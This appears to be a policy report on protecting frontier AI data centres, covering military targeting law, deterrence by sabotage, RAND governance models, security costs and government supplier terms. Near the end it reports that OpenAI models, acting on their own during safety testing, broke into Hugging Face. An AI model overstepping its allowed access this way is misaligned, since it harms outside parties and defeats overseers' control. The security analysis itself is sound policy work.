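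The four roles affect this test differently. A data centre that the military owns and uses is a lawful target from the start. A private site on a base is easier to classify as a target if it provides the Army with computing power instead of rent. Air defence batteries are also lawful targets, so putting one beside a campus increases the danger to the people who work there. Advance plans to commandeer a site could also make it a target, because "purpose" includes intended future use.

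States also have a duty, as far as feasible, to keep military targets away from densely populated areas. According to Nieberg, the Army has considered a parcel at Fort Hood within half a mile of homes and businesses, and several at Fort Bragg within half a mile of civilian housing. Dugway, in the Utah desert, is a better choice in this respect.

The objection that military guards would make a data centre a target has limits. Iranian media said the Bahrain site was hit to find out whether it supported the American military, so an attacker may act on suspicion alone. Leading AI companies already supply the Pentagon's classified networks, and an enemy could cite that to justify an attack even if no soldiers guard the site. Housing military work in separate buildings would protect the civilian halls more than keeping the armed forces out of site defence.

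### Deterrence by sabotage

The most radical objection is that perfectly defending a data centre might start a war. It follows from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI). They expect that a state which saw a rival racing towards vastly superhuman AI would fear that the rival would either lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. The threatened state would therefore sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert hacking and going as far as attacking power plants or data centres.

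Each state holds back because it knows that rivals could easily disrupt its AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the great powers. The paper recommends that states keep the arrangement stable, for instance by building large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. It also recommends that developers protect model weights from terrorists and other rogue actors.

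If they are right, the threat to data centres helps keep the peace. If the United States began building a missile shield over its leading campus, China would see that it was about to lose its last means of stopping the project, and might strike before the shield was ready. Stronger network security could have a similar but smaller effect, because a state that can no longer slow a rival's training run by hacking has only more violent options left.

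Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, replied in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the theory depends on states being able to see one another's progress, which is harder than its authors admit. A government may attack needlessly if it overestimates its rival's progress, or fail to act in time if it underestimates it. The chillers at Colossus 2, for example, look the same from space whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a dangerous new model.

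Arnold's reply weakens the case for leaving sites exposed, because a deterrent that depends on guesswork may fail even if nobody builds missile defences. Such defences could still be provocative, since a government that can't see inside a data centre may treat the interceptors around it as evidence of what is there. Guards, vetting and defences against small drones are much weaker evidence, because every state has reasons to want them, but they leave the site just as vulnerable to missiles.

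## How could private operators be made to comply?

A developer that has no federal contract and leases no federal land can ignore almost every federal security rule for AI. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to close that gap. They compared seven American security schemes, interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, and sketched four governance models.

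| Model | Who sets the rule | Who inspects | Penalty | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced standards for high-risk developers | A regulator in the Commerce Department, under a new law | The regulator, with attack tests by the NSA or CISA | Fines, suspension of training, public naming | Nobody entirely, but developers of smaller models have light duties |
| Authorisation to sell to the government | The White House budget office and purchasing officials | Accredited private assessors | Loss of permission to sell | Developers with no federal customers |
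| Industry certification | A consortium of developers | Auditors the consortium accredits | Loss of the certificate, public naming | Developers that don't join |
| Self-regulation with closer government help | Each company, with guidance from NIST | Nobody, unless the company asks | None | Any developer that declines |

In a RAND report, Mitch and colleagues expect enforced standards to provide the most security and place the greatest burden on industry. This is a judgement, because they found too little public data on regulated firms to determine which kind of scheme protects best. They also interviewed few current employees of AI developers.

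### Enforced standards

Under RAND's strictest model, Congress would turn CAISI into a regulator with a five-member board. Developers would register their models and report the amount of computing used to train them. Developers in the top tier would also write a security plan for the regulator to approve, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and submit to inspections and simulated attacks. The law would protect employees who reported violations.

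A developer that failed an inspection would get a deadline to fix the problem, such as 30 days for a critical flaw, and could be fined if it missed it. RAND's sample fine for the worst violations starts at $10 million and grows by $5 million a day, with a cap of perhaps 2 per cent of annual revenue. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would reach its $400 million cap after 78 days. That amount is about 1 per cent of Epoch AI's cost estimate for Colossus 2, so a company in a close race might prefer to pay. The power to suspend training is a much stronger threat, if the regulator is willing to use it.

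Even this model aims only for roughly SL3 and SL4. A law that demanded SL5 today would demand something that nobody has yet built.

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for strict enforcement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every plant, and the owner must be able to defeat the design basis threat. Inspectors test this with mock attacks, in which a trained team tries to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to damage the reactor core. In the 1990s these tests found significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants. The tests were also too easy. Congress's audit agency, GAO, reported in 2003 that each plant faced a test about once every eight years and often added guards for it. The mock attackers carried rubber guns and had no training in terrorist tactics.

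Congress responded in 2005 by requiring a mock attack at each nuclear plant at least every three years. The next year GAO pointed out a new conflict of interest, because the industry had hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the attackers, and Wackenhut also supplied the guards at about half of the plants. An AI regulator could avoid that conflict by using government teams for the mock attacks.

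A binding security scheme can disappear, as the one for chemical plants did. Congress authorised the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2006, and the Department of Homeland Security issued the rules in 2007. A site that held more than a set amount of certain dangerous chemicals had to report them. If the department judged the site high-risk, the owner had to write a plan to meet 18 performance standards, such as deterring theft and controlling access.

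The scheme started slowly. In 2013 GAO estimated that the department might need another seven to nine years to review a backlog of about 3,120 plans. The department eventually cleared the backlog. By 2023 CFATS covered about 3,200 sites, and CISA, which by then ran the scheme, was making about 160 inspections a month and finding at least one security gap in more than a third of them.

Congress then let the law expire on 28 July 2023. CISA could no longer enforce the sites' security plans, check their workers against the terrorist watch list, or inspect the sites to see whether owners had kept their fences and cameras. A law for AI sites could also lapse if it needs periodic renewal.

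### Permission to sell to the government

RAND's purchasing model needs no new law. The White House budget office would tell agencies to buy AI only from authorised developers, and purchasing officials would put that condition into federal contracts. The office that already approves cloud services under FedRAMP would run the scheme. The scheme's top tier, for models that handle secret data or inform military decisions, would require SL5, a stricter level than RAND's mandatory model requires. However, a developer could avoid the top tier by not selling models for those uses.

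Section 1513 of the defence act for 2026 takes a similar route for the Pentagon alone. Based on the account in Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026), a law firm's guide, the framework would reach a company in four steps:

1. The Pentagon writes the framework as an extension of its existing security schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC).
2. Officials amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's own purchasing rules, so that AI contractors must follow the framework.
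3. Contracting officers put the new terms into contracts.
4. The company shows that it complies, or loses the chance to win or keep the work.

CMMC has three levels. At Level 1, a company checks itself against 15 basic safeguards. Level 2 covers sensitive but unclassified information and has 110 requirements from a NIST standard, SP 800-171. Level 3 adds 24 more requirements, and government assessors check compliance.

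On 13 July, according to a Department of War notice, the Pentagon suspended the phase of the scheme that would have required many Level 2 contractors to get an outside assessment from 10 November 2026, and kept only the self-assessments of the first phase. Byte Back (2026) reports that an under secretary also told contracting officers to remove outside certification and Level 3 assessments from new solicitations, and later from existing contracts.

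Officials feared that the scheme would drive small firms out of defence work, and there were too few approved assessors, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported that there were only about 100 in May, when experts thought the Pentagon needed thousands. More than half of the respondents to a Pentagon request for comments supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). By late October, a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

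For now the Pentagon relies on self-assessments, which have a poor record, and some government-led checks. Mitch and colleagues describe a 2019 audit that found defence contractors that lacked basic protections such as multifactor login, although they had attested to meeting the rules. In 2021 the contractor MORSECORP gave itself 104 points out of 110, but an outside consultant scored it at minus 142 the next year. The company paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the Justice Department's claims, but contractors face such costs only if someone discovers the false score.

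The AI framework also has to fit a scheme that Congress designed for another purpose. SP 800-171 protects the confidentiality of documents and data. It does little to stop an attacker from shutting down the chillers, and it falls well short of the national-security-system protection that section 1513 calls for in the case of the most capable AI. Akin Gump's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation* describes a conflicting provision of the same legislation, section 866, which directs the Pentagon to reduce contract-specific cyber rules.

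Turning such provisions into purchasing rules can take two to four years or longer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*. CMMC grew out of the defence act for 2020 and took almost six years to reach contracts. At that pace, the AI rule would arrive in late 2031, some years after the Security Level 5 Task Force hopes to have SL5 ready.

Contract requirements don't bind a developer with no Pentagon contract, because the penalty for breaking them is the loss of Pentagon business. Crowell & Moring expect the framework to influence the wider market and perhaps become a de facto standard. That could happen if insurers or large customers start asking developers to follow it, but neither would have a duty to ask.

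Even some developers that serve the government don't have to meet all of its security requirements. Agencies can use several frontier models through approved cloud services, but Mitch and colleagues point out that this doesn't oblige the developers to apply the full federal controls where they build the models.

### Cleared contractors and federal tenants

The National Industrial Security Program, which President George H. W. Bush created in January 1993, covers classified contracts and is much stricter than CMMC. A company needs a facility clearance before it can do classified work. Its senior managers need personal clearances, and the company must limit foreign influence over its decisions, run an insider-threat programme and report suspicious contacts. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency inspects companies and can withdraw a company's clearance, which ends its classified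 work. An employee who mishandles secrets can go to prison.

Its weak point is also inspection. GAO found in 2018 that the agency's predecessor could not review about 60 per cent of cleared sites in fiscal year 2016. A company also can't join the system on its own initiative, because an agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it. A frontier developer with no classified work therefore stays outside the system, however valuable its model weights are.

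The government can set security terms in leases of federal land, even for companies that sell it nothing. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina as sites for AI data centres and power plants. Executive Order 14141 would have required such leases to include security standards and checks on investors, but President Trump revoked it that month. The department can still negotiate similar terms. It could, for example, bar a tenant from bringing in protected model weights until an inspector had approved the data hall, and reserve the right to inspect again without notice.

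Eviction, the harshest penalty under a lease, isn't very credible once a tenant has spent $30 billion on a campus. Smaller penalties would work better, such as refusing permission to open the next data hall. The lease terms also can't be much harsher than those on private land nearby, or developers will build there instead. Leases are most useful for testing a standard on a few willing tenants before Congress considers imposing it on everyone.

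### An industry body

Under RAND's third model, developers would form a consortium, write shared standards and accredit auditors. Government officials could attend but not vote. The members know their own systems, so they might choose cheaper and more effective measures than a regulator would, and update them faster. But overly strict rules would discourage firms from joining, and a member that disliked an audit could leave.

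The payment card industry runs a successful scheme of this kind, largely because a shop that can't take cards loses sales. (Researchers still found that some approved scanning tools missed known flaws, so firms with serious weaknesses received certificates.) No AI certificate matters as much to a developer's business. Chip makers and cloud companies could change that by refusing to supply uncertified developers, but they would be turning away their best customers. Belfield suggests that governments apply the pressure instead, by letting only developers that accept oversight accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. That would make certification compulsory in practice.

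The electricity industry moved from voluntary standards to binding rules. For decades the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and its predecessor issued standards that some utilities didn't follow. After the 2003 blackout, NERC asked for legal powers, and Congress made its standards enforceable in 2005. The industry still drafts them, but a federal regulator approves them, and fines can exceed $1 million a day.

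On 16 April 2013, attackers cut telephone cables near the Metcalf substation in California and then shot at it, damaging 17 transformers. In March 2014 the regulator gave NERC 90 days to propose a physical security standard, and the resulting standard, CIP-014, took effect in October 2015. An owner must identify which of its substations could destabilise the wider grid if lost, and have an independent party check the list. It must then assess the threats to each one and write a security plan for another outside reviewer to examine, but the standard doesn't prescribe specific measures such as walls or cameras.

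In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut power to about 45,000 customers. CIP-014 was not meant to cover local substations like these. NERC reviewed the standard and advised in April 2023 against extending it to more sites, but found that owners were assessing their risks inconsistently. The CIP-014 case suggests that an industry can write a standard within months when a regulator can require one. It also shows that when a standard covers only the most critical sites, attacks on other sites can still cause large outages.

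### Self-regulation and the SL5 sprint

Current federal policy is closest to RAND's fourth model. Companies decide how to protect their sites, and under NSPM-11 the government offers help to those that want it. RAND would also give developers a single agency to contact and have their staff vetted in a similar way to transport workers. The people RAND interviewed complained that government warnings were sometimes irrelevant and that too many agencies were involved.

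Sharing information also requires a stable law. The 2015 act that protects companies when they share cyber threat data was due to expire in September 2025 and is now due to expire in December 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) supports a House provision that would extend the act to 2035.

Nevo's proposal, published by the Institute for Progress, is the most ambitious plan for government help. The National Security Council and the White House science office would lead a two-to-three-year sprint. DARPA would develop ways to prove that software has no hidden flaws, the Commerce Department would map supply chains, and CISA would work out how to screen staff with help from the agency that runs federal background checks. The Pentagon or the Energy Department would lead construction of the full-scale SL5 sites,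 which the government would own and run with private partners, as it does the national laboratories.

The sprint also includes quarterly "live-fire" exercises, in which the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using secret software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords. Companies would have to quickly fix any critical weaknesses found. A CIA break-in at an American company would need careful legal authority because the agency's work inside the United States is limited.

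Nevo aims to give the country the option of SL5 without obliging anyone to use it. The sprint alone would not make a reluctant developer improve its security. But it would show what SL5 costs and whether it works, which a regulator needs to know before making it compulsory. It would also give the government somewhere to move a model that was found after training to be dangerous.

### One campus under four models

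Suppose a developer with no federal contract rents a privately owned campus in Ohio and trains a frontier model there. The company that made the chillers can adjust them remotely, and all its engineers share one password.

Under enforced standards, the developer registers the model and is placed in the top tier. An NSA team finds the password, and the regulator gives the developer 30 days to fix the problem. But the landlord owns the chillers and RAND's model regulates developers, so the developer needs a lease that lets it demand the change. If the landlord refuses, the developer faces the fines and perhaps a halt to training. A better law would place a duty on whoever controls the equipment.

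Under the purchasing model, nothing happens unless the developer later wants federal customers. It then has to seek authorisation, and the assessor may find the password. But the developer could also decide that federal sales aren't worth the trouble.

An industry body helps if the developer joins. When an auditor reports a problem, the developer must fix it or lose its certificate. The developer can also resign from the body, which has little effect on it unless its customers care.

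Under self-regulation, the NSA might learn that a foreign service has stolen the password and warn the developer. That warning could be more valuable than an annual audit because it concerns a real attack, but it helps only if the developer accepts it and the landlord acts on it. Of the four models, only enforced standards would be certain to apply to this campus, and Congress would have to pass them first.

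### Which sites should a rule cover?

RAND suggests sorting developers by the amount of computing used to train their models, with a top tier above 10^26 operations and a bottom tier below 10^23. A company can estimate this amount before training begins, and an inspector can check it against the chips and time used. Belfield adds that a high threshold spares most of the industry, since few companies can afford training on that scale.

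Computing thresholds go out of date quickly. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (40 per cent of its rated speed), Colossus 2 could pass 10^26 operations in about two days and 10^23 in under three minutes. Better training methods can also leave the thresholds too high. If such methods halve the computing needed every eight months, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations two years later with an eighth of the computing, and so drop into the middle tier. A regulator would need to revise the thresholds often, and in different directions for different purposes.

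A capability threshold is closer to the real concern. For example, a rule could cover any model that can find serious software flaws without help. But developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, when the weights already exist and it is too late to rebuild the data centre that holds them. A threshold based on use would cover models that run power grids or advise generals, but it would miss a model that a developer keeps for its own research, which may be the one a rival state most wants to steal.

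All three measures describe the model, but a thief or saboteur attacks a site. One possible solution is to follow CFATS, which covered any site that held enough of a dangerous chemical, regardless of who made it. A rule for AI could likewise cover every site that stores the weights of a designated model, including cloud data centres that have never been used for training. For new construction, the planned size of a campus could determine which building standards apply, since the owner knows the size before building begins.

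### When a checklist replaces security

A security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the detailed rules for classified work were easier to follow because they left little room for doubt. Specific rules are also easier to enforce, since an inspector can see, for example, whether a door has two locks.

A company that follows a security checklist may stop thinking about risks once it has ticked every box, and attackers look for what the list left out. Checklists also become outdated. By 2020 the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cyber guidance for chemical plants in more than ten years, according to a GAO review that Mitch and colleagues cite. AI hardware changes every year or two, so a list that old would be of little use.

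The alternative is to require a result, such as "a leading state's hackers can't copy the weights", and let the company decide how to achieve it. That suits sites as different as a training campus and a small hall that only runs models. But someone must then judge whether the company's plan is good enough, which takes more skill than checking that required locks are installed, and the company has an interest in a lenient assessment.

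Mock attacks reduce the problem because a site that looks perfect on paper can still fail one. They work best when the attackers choose the date, have insiders' passwords and don't work for the company that supplies the guards. They can also become a ritual, as happened with the rubber guns. A team that spends two weeks on a site can't imitate an SL5-class operation, which may involve 1,000 people for years. Failing a mock attack is therefore strong evidence that a site is insecure, but passing is much weaker evidence that it could keep out a determined state.

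## What does higher security cost a private operator?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what SL5 would add to the cost of an AI data centre. The closest figure is from Jeffrey Ladish, who guessed in February 2024 that SL5 would take about a third of the total budget of an AI company or division, but said he had no well-calibrated estimate. The share may now be smaller, because budgets have grown a great deal since then and some security costs don't grow with them.

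Besides costing money, higher security may delay the opening of a data hall, make researchers wait for permission to run experiments, and prevent a company from selling its best model or hiring the engineer it wants.

### Construction and delay

Ordinary data centres cost an average of $10.7 million per megawatt to build in 2025, up from $7.7 million in 2020, according to the property firm JLL, cited in IronPros' *Data Center Boom Strains Preconstruction Capacity as Costs Rise*. These figures probably exclude the chips, because Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 2 work out at about $38 million per megawatt.

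If shielding, mantraps and stronger walls added a fifth (an invented figure, for illustration) to the construction cost of a 1,000-megawatt campus, the extra bill would be about $2.1 billion. That is less than 6 per cent of the campus's total cost of $38 billion.

Delay could easily cost as much as the hardened building. If $38 billion of chips and buildings lose their value evenly over five years, they lose about $630 million a month, even while idle, so a delay of three and a half months would be enough. A developer could avoid some of this cost by having the chips delivered later, but would still lose the time.

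The only published figure for the cost of delay comes from *2026 US Data Center Construction*, a blog post by Archdesk, which sells construction software. The post estimates that a 60-megawatt site loses about $14.2 million in revenue for each month of delay. At that rate, a 1,000-megawatt campus would lose about $237 million a month, though both figures are rough.

Building the protection in from the start reduces the delay, but the company then pays for walls and shielding that it may never need. It may also have to replace equipment sooner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend short, fixed lifetimes for hardware in sensitive environments, so that an attacker has less time to exploit it, but they don't say how short. Replacing AI chips every four years instead of five, for example, would raise a company's yearly spending on them by a quarter.

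### Slower research

No one has published a measurement of how much strict security slows AI research. Thiergart said in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of government programmes, in which each person knows only a small part of the work, would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies.

To limit the damage, Thiergart and colleagues allow experiments that nobody has fully reviewed to run on the SL5 Network, outside the weight enclaves, on confined machines with few privileges. If AI systems inside that network do most of the research, fewer people will have to work under the restrictions.

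Even a small slowdown in research puts a developer further behind each year. In the estimate RAND cites, better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months. A developer whose research runs 10 per cent slower than a rival's falls 1.2 months behind in a year, and at that rate would need about 11 per cent more computing to get the same result. After two years it would need about 23 per cent more. This assumes that each company relies only on its own discoveries. Companies also learn from published work and from one another, which would narrow the gap.

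### Customers on the other side of an air gap

Because the SL5 Network is air-gapped, a company can't sell access to the models on it. Thiergart listed as an open question whether developers could keep running models for users at SL5.

The draft answers that developers will increasingly get the most value from such models by using them for their own research, not by selling access to customers. That may be true of a company close to automating AI research. Until then, a developer that follows the draft either loses the revenue from its best model or keeps a second copy at a less secure site to serve customers.

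One compromise is to protect each model most strictly while it is new. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that a state trying to reach the leading edge has to steal models before their release, because stealing a public one leaves it months behind. A developer could keep a model inside the SL5 Network for its first few months, then move a copy to an ordinary data centre and start selling it. It would lose a few months of sales instead of all of them. This doesn't help if the older model would still be dangerous if stolen.

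### A smaller pool of staff

Strict vetting rules out some good candidates and makes others wait. Thiergart considers the American clearance process too slow for the AI industry. She also says, citing informal numbers, that a very high proportion of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens, and that companies may be unable to replace some of them.

The SL5 draft sets no citizenship requirement, but RAND's strictest level for research methods would limit access to people cleared by a single country, for example Americans with security clearances. A company that adopted this level would have to move its foreign researchers to other work or lose them to competitors, and those researchers would still know the methods they had already learned.

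Finding staff is a much bigger problem than paying them. If the 125 escorts in the earlier example cost $200,000 each per year (another invented figure), the total is $25 million a year, which is tiny for a campus that costs tens of billions. But the operator also has to find 125 people who can pass the strictest checks and are willing to live near the site. Thiergart thinks it would be extremely hard to get leading engineers to move to the desert.

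Vetting also gives hackers a new target. Ladish recalls that Chinese state hackers stole 22 million records from the federal personnel office, including forms on which clearance applicants list their debts, relationships and foreign contacts. The SL5 draft asks companies to collect similar forms from their employees, which the companies would then have to protect from theft.

### What the walls leave exposed

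All this spending on a data centre would still leave research methods poorly protected. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal such methods, including six they added to RAND's earlier work on model weights. Examples are reading a screen over someone's shoulder, questioning a former employee, and drawing a researcher out in conversation.

Twenty experts took part in the study, through a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and follow-up interviews. They considered human spying the most serious threat. They also thought even amateurs could carry out some attacks, such as using exposed passwords, exploiting misconfigured systems and tricking staff. A company's own AI tools are another risk, because a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may show an employee a method that belongs to another team.

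RAND's five levels for protecting methods match its five classes of attacker. Levels 1 and 2 are mostly good practice and cost little. At level 3, a company formally labels its secrets, bans personal devices from AI research, and spot-checks staff. These measures begin to interfere with the work. Levels 4 and 5 would change how researchers live as well as how they work.

| | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
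| Remote work | Only from approved, fixed locations | None on protected methods |
| Travel | Advance approval, with limits on risky destinations | Security review and senior approval; a ban for some roles or places |
| Communication | Review of papers, posts and social media; no sharing through personal devices | Discussion only inside approved secure areas |
| Personal life | Disclosure of relationships that could expose someone to pressure; searches on leaving secure areas | Possibly living on or next to the site |
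| Teamwork | Separate encryption for each group of secrets | No access to more than one of the most sensitive groups |

The restriction in the last row may hurt an operator most, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. Someone who knows a new model design might see at once how to use another team's training trick, but at level 5 neither would hear about the other's work.

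The experts generally agreed that security was necessary and that strong security would be costly, but they disagreed about whether the benefit would justify the disruption in a particular company. Former intelligence officials mostly thought soundproofing and shielded rooms were essential, while some people from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

A company doesn't have to protect every method this way, since some stay valuable for only a few weeks. Keeping methods at level 2 and only the weights at level 4 is much cheaper, but the company would be accepting that a capable state could probably learn its methods.

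### Why careful companies can lose

Some simple sums show why a developer tends to spend too little on security. Suppose better protection costs a developer $3 billion and reduces the chance that a foreign state steals its model from 30 to 10 per cent. A theft would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else $20 billion. (All these numbers are invented.)

On average, the protection saves the developer a fifth of $5 billion, or $1 billion. Because the protection costs $3 billion, the developer ends up $2 billion worse off. Society as a whole saves a fifth of $25 billion, or $5 billion, which is $2 billion more than the cost. A developer that looks only at its own accounts will therefore turn down a project that is worth doing for society.

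Competition makes this worse. If three developers have equally good models, a thief needs to rob only one of them. If each faces a 30 per cent risk and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses its model is about 66 per cent. That falls to 56 per cent if one developer pays for the better protection, and to 27 per cent if all three do. The first developer to act therefore spends $3 billion for a fairly small improvement, and even that estimate is optimistic, because a thief who fails at one company can try harder at the next.

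Google DeepMind (2025) describes security as a "collective-action problem" because one company's precautions do society much less good if the others don't take them too. Developers have begun to account for this in their policies. In February, Anthropic (2026) published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for limiting catastrophic risks. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, notes that the company had previously presented some of the industry-wide recommendations as its own commitments.

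The policy is evidence that even a company that stresses safety doesn't want to bear every cost alone. However, it covers much more than site security, and Anthropic still promises certain protections whatever its rivals do. A sceptic could also say that insisting everyone must act gives the company a convenient reason to do less.

Governments can change operators' financial incentives for security without taking over their sites. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends clearer legal liability, support for AI insurance, and basic security conditions in approvals for new infrastructure. Thiergart suggests cheaper power or exemptions from building rules for companies that reach a high security level. Faster approval could also be a powerful reward, since on the figures above, opening the campus three and a half months early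 would pay for the hardened building.

Insurance looks less promising for theft by states, because insurers set prices from past losses and no theft of a frontier model has been publicly confirmed. Customer demand will help only partly. CNAS expects businesses and government agencies to demand more safety and security than consumers do, but a bank choosing an AI supplier worries mainly about its own data and has little reason to pay extra to keep the model's weights from a foreign state.

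### Terms for military suppliers

A company that accepts government help or contracts may also give up some independence. Two sections of NSPM-11, the June 2026 White House memorandum, set terms for AI suppliers that are separate from any building security rule.

Section 2(c) requires the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on for their missions, or block its use. A company must also be unable to make material changes to the system without the government's knowledge and approval. The aim is to prevent a supplier from switching off a system during a war.

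Section 3(b) penalises companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. The Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads must have these companies' contracts terminated, including work done as a subcontractor, as far as the law allows. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year where national security requires it, but must report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days.

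The penalty covers more than kill switches. Section 2 also bars national security agencies from developing or using American AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. The memorandum doesn't define "pattern of conduct", so a supplier can't be sure which disagreements would put its contracts at risk.

A supplier may also have good reasons to keep some control. If it finds a dangerous flaw in its model, it may want to stop the model at once or replace it. Under section 2(c), the government makes that decision for systems its forces depend on. That is reasonable when soldiers are using the system, provided someone in government can understand a supplier's warning and act on it quickly.

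### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The terms followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which Nguyen and Horowitz describe in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two essays published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States, but the Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. A legal battle followed.

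The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about how the military could use a model, not about data centre security. It still shows that a disagreement over control can lead the Pentagon to give up a leading supplier and a supplier to risk losing the Pentagon's business.

The national security agencies and AI companies need each other. Nguyen, a former chief data scientist for operations at the NSA, writes that the agencies run on AI infrastructure they don't own and can't easily stop using. They protect themselves by buying from several rivals, so that no single company can exploit their dependence. The companies want contracts, intelligence about threats and help with vetting. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the country gains if it loses the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies.

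Some co-operation on security continued all the same. Anthropic consulted the government closely about its cryptography findings later in the year.

### Do supplier terms lead to rules for sites?

Section 2(c) and data centre security are legally separate. A developer could satisfy section 2(c) while leaving its training campus badly guarded, and a campus that met SL5 could still house a model that the company can switch off remotely. A developer with no national security business has no contract to lose under section 3(b).

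In practice, one could lead to the other in three ways. The most direct is hosting. If the armed forces use a model that runs in the supplier's own data centre, the supplier can turn off the machines even if it has promised not to. Section 2(c) is about this ability. The government may therefore want the model at a site that it controls, or one where the supplier's staff can't act alone. That would increase demand for the high-security facilities that NSPM-11 calls for and create another copy of the weights to protect.

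Federal purchasing rules could also turn voluntary security advice into a condition of sale. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the law firm Wiley expects that the practices in NIST's draft analysis of AI data centres may end up in federal procurement requirements and in wider commercial practice. The comment period for the draft, by Guo and Tomlinson, closed on 25 September. Section 1513 of the defence act is meant to have a similar effect on the Pentagon's AI contractors.

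A company that depends on the government for revenue and warnings may also agree, under informal pressure, to site security measures that no law requires. Section 3(b) increases that pressure because officials can point to the risk of contract termination. The memorandum lists sharing threat intelligence as a possible reason for an exception, which suggests that its drafters realised a contract dispute could interrupt security work.

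There is no public evidence that officials have used a supplier contract to force a company to change how it guards a commercial campus. It is plausible that they will, especially with companies that sell a lot to the armed forces.

### Who should run the sites?

Proposals range from leaving the sites in private hands, as now, to having the state take them over.

The case for private operation with voluntary help rests on technology companies' expertise. Ladish wants much more government involvement, but he thinks most of the best defensive engineers work for these companies, which also understand AI systems best. Government pay and bureaucracy make it hard to attract such engineers. CNAS adds that rigid rules are unlikely to work while the technology changes so quickly.

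Even with government help, security may cost a developer more than it is worth. In the example above, free government advice would have to cut the developer's bill from $3 billion to less than $1 billion for the protection to pay for itself.

If every American developer must meet the same binding security standard, none of them falls behind the others by adopting stronger protections first. Because the companies stay privately owned, they can still choose their own research and customers. They could still fall behind foreign rivals that don't have to comply.

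A costly standard also favours large companies. If compliance costs $2 billion a year regardless of a company's size, it takes 4 per cent of the revenue of a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, and all the revenue of one with $2 billion. The smaller company might sell itself to the larger one or stop building frontier models.

CNAS already sees meaningful concentration among the companies that supply chips, data centres and models. It warns that a too-big-to-fail provider could weaken the government's power to protect national security. A rule meant to increase public control could therefore reduce it. Exempting smaller models would lessen the problem, as would shared campuses where small developers could rent secure computing. But CNAS doesn't assume that more competitors are always better, because access to powerful AI is harder to control when many companies have it.

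Nevo proposes that the government own full-scale SL5 sites and that contractors run them. The government would pay for protection that mostly benefits the public, and could provide clearances and equipment that private companies can't get. Developers could use the sites for their most sensitive models and keep their other business elsewhere.

A serious drawback of higher security would be less outside scrutiny of safety. Independent testers already struggle to examine new models before release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers say they now get days instead of weeks. At a government SL5 site, a tester would probably need a clearance or an escort, would have to wait for someone to approve the test software, and might not be allowed to publish the results. A private SL5 site would have some of the same problems, but officials would be more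 likely to classify a tester's findings at a government-owned site.

Axios also reported that OpenAI's models, acting on their own during safety testing in July, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. An air-gapped network would have stopped the models from reaching another company, but if the same behaviour had stayed within the site, outsiders might never have learned of it. A site could reserve space and time for independent testers and publish a summary of their findings. It could also protect employees who report problems, as RAND recommends even at level 2. CNAS wants companies to tell the government about certain severe risks from their internal use of AI, which would inform officials but not the public.

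**Full state control.** Ladish argues that combining AI development in a single national project would make it more secure. More companies give attackers more targets, and some would be weaker than others even if all had to meet SL5. A single project would also end the race between American developers, which puts the careful ones at a disadvantage.

But consolidation would give a saboteur one target instead of several, and a poor defence would put everything at risk. Ladish points out that the government's security record is mixed, since hackers have broken into the NSA, the FBI and the Office of Personnel Management. He favours a partnership, with ways to hold officials to account, over handing the problem to the government alone.

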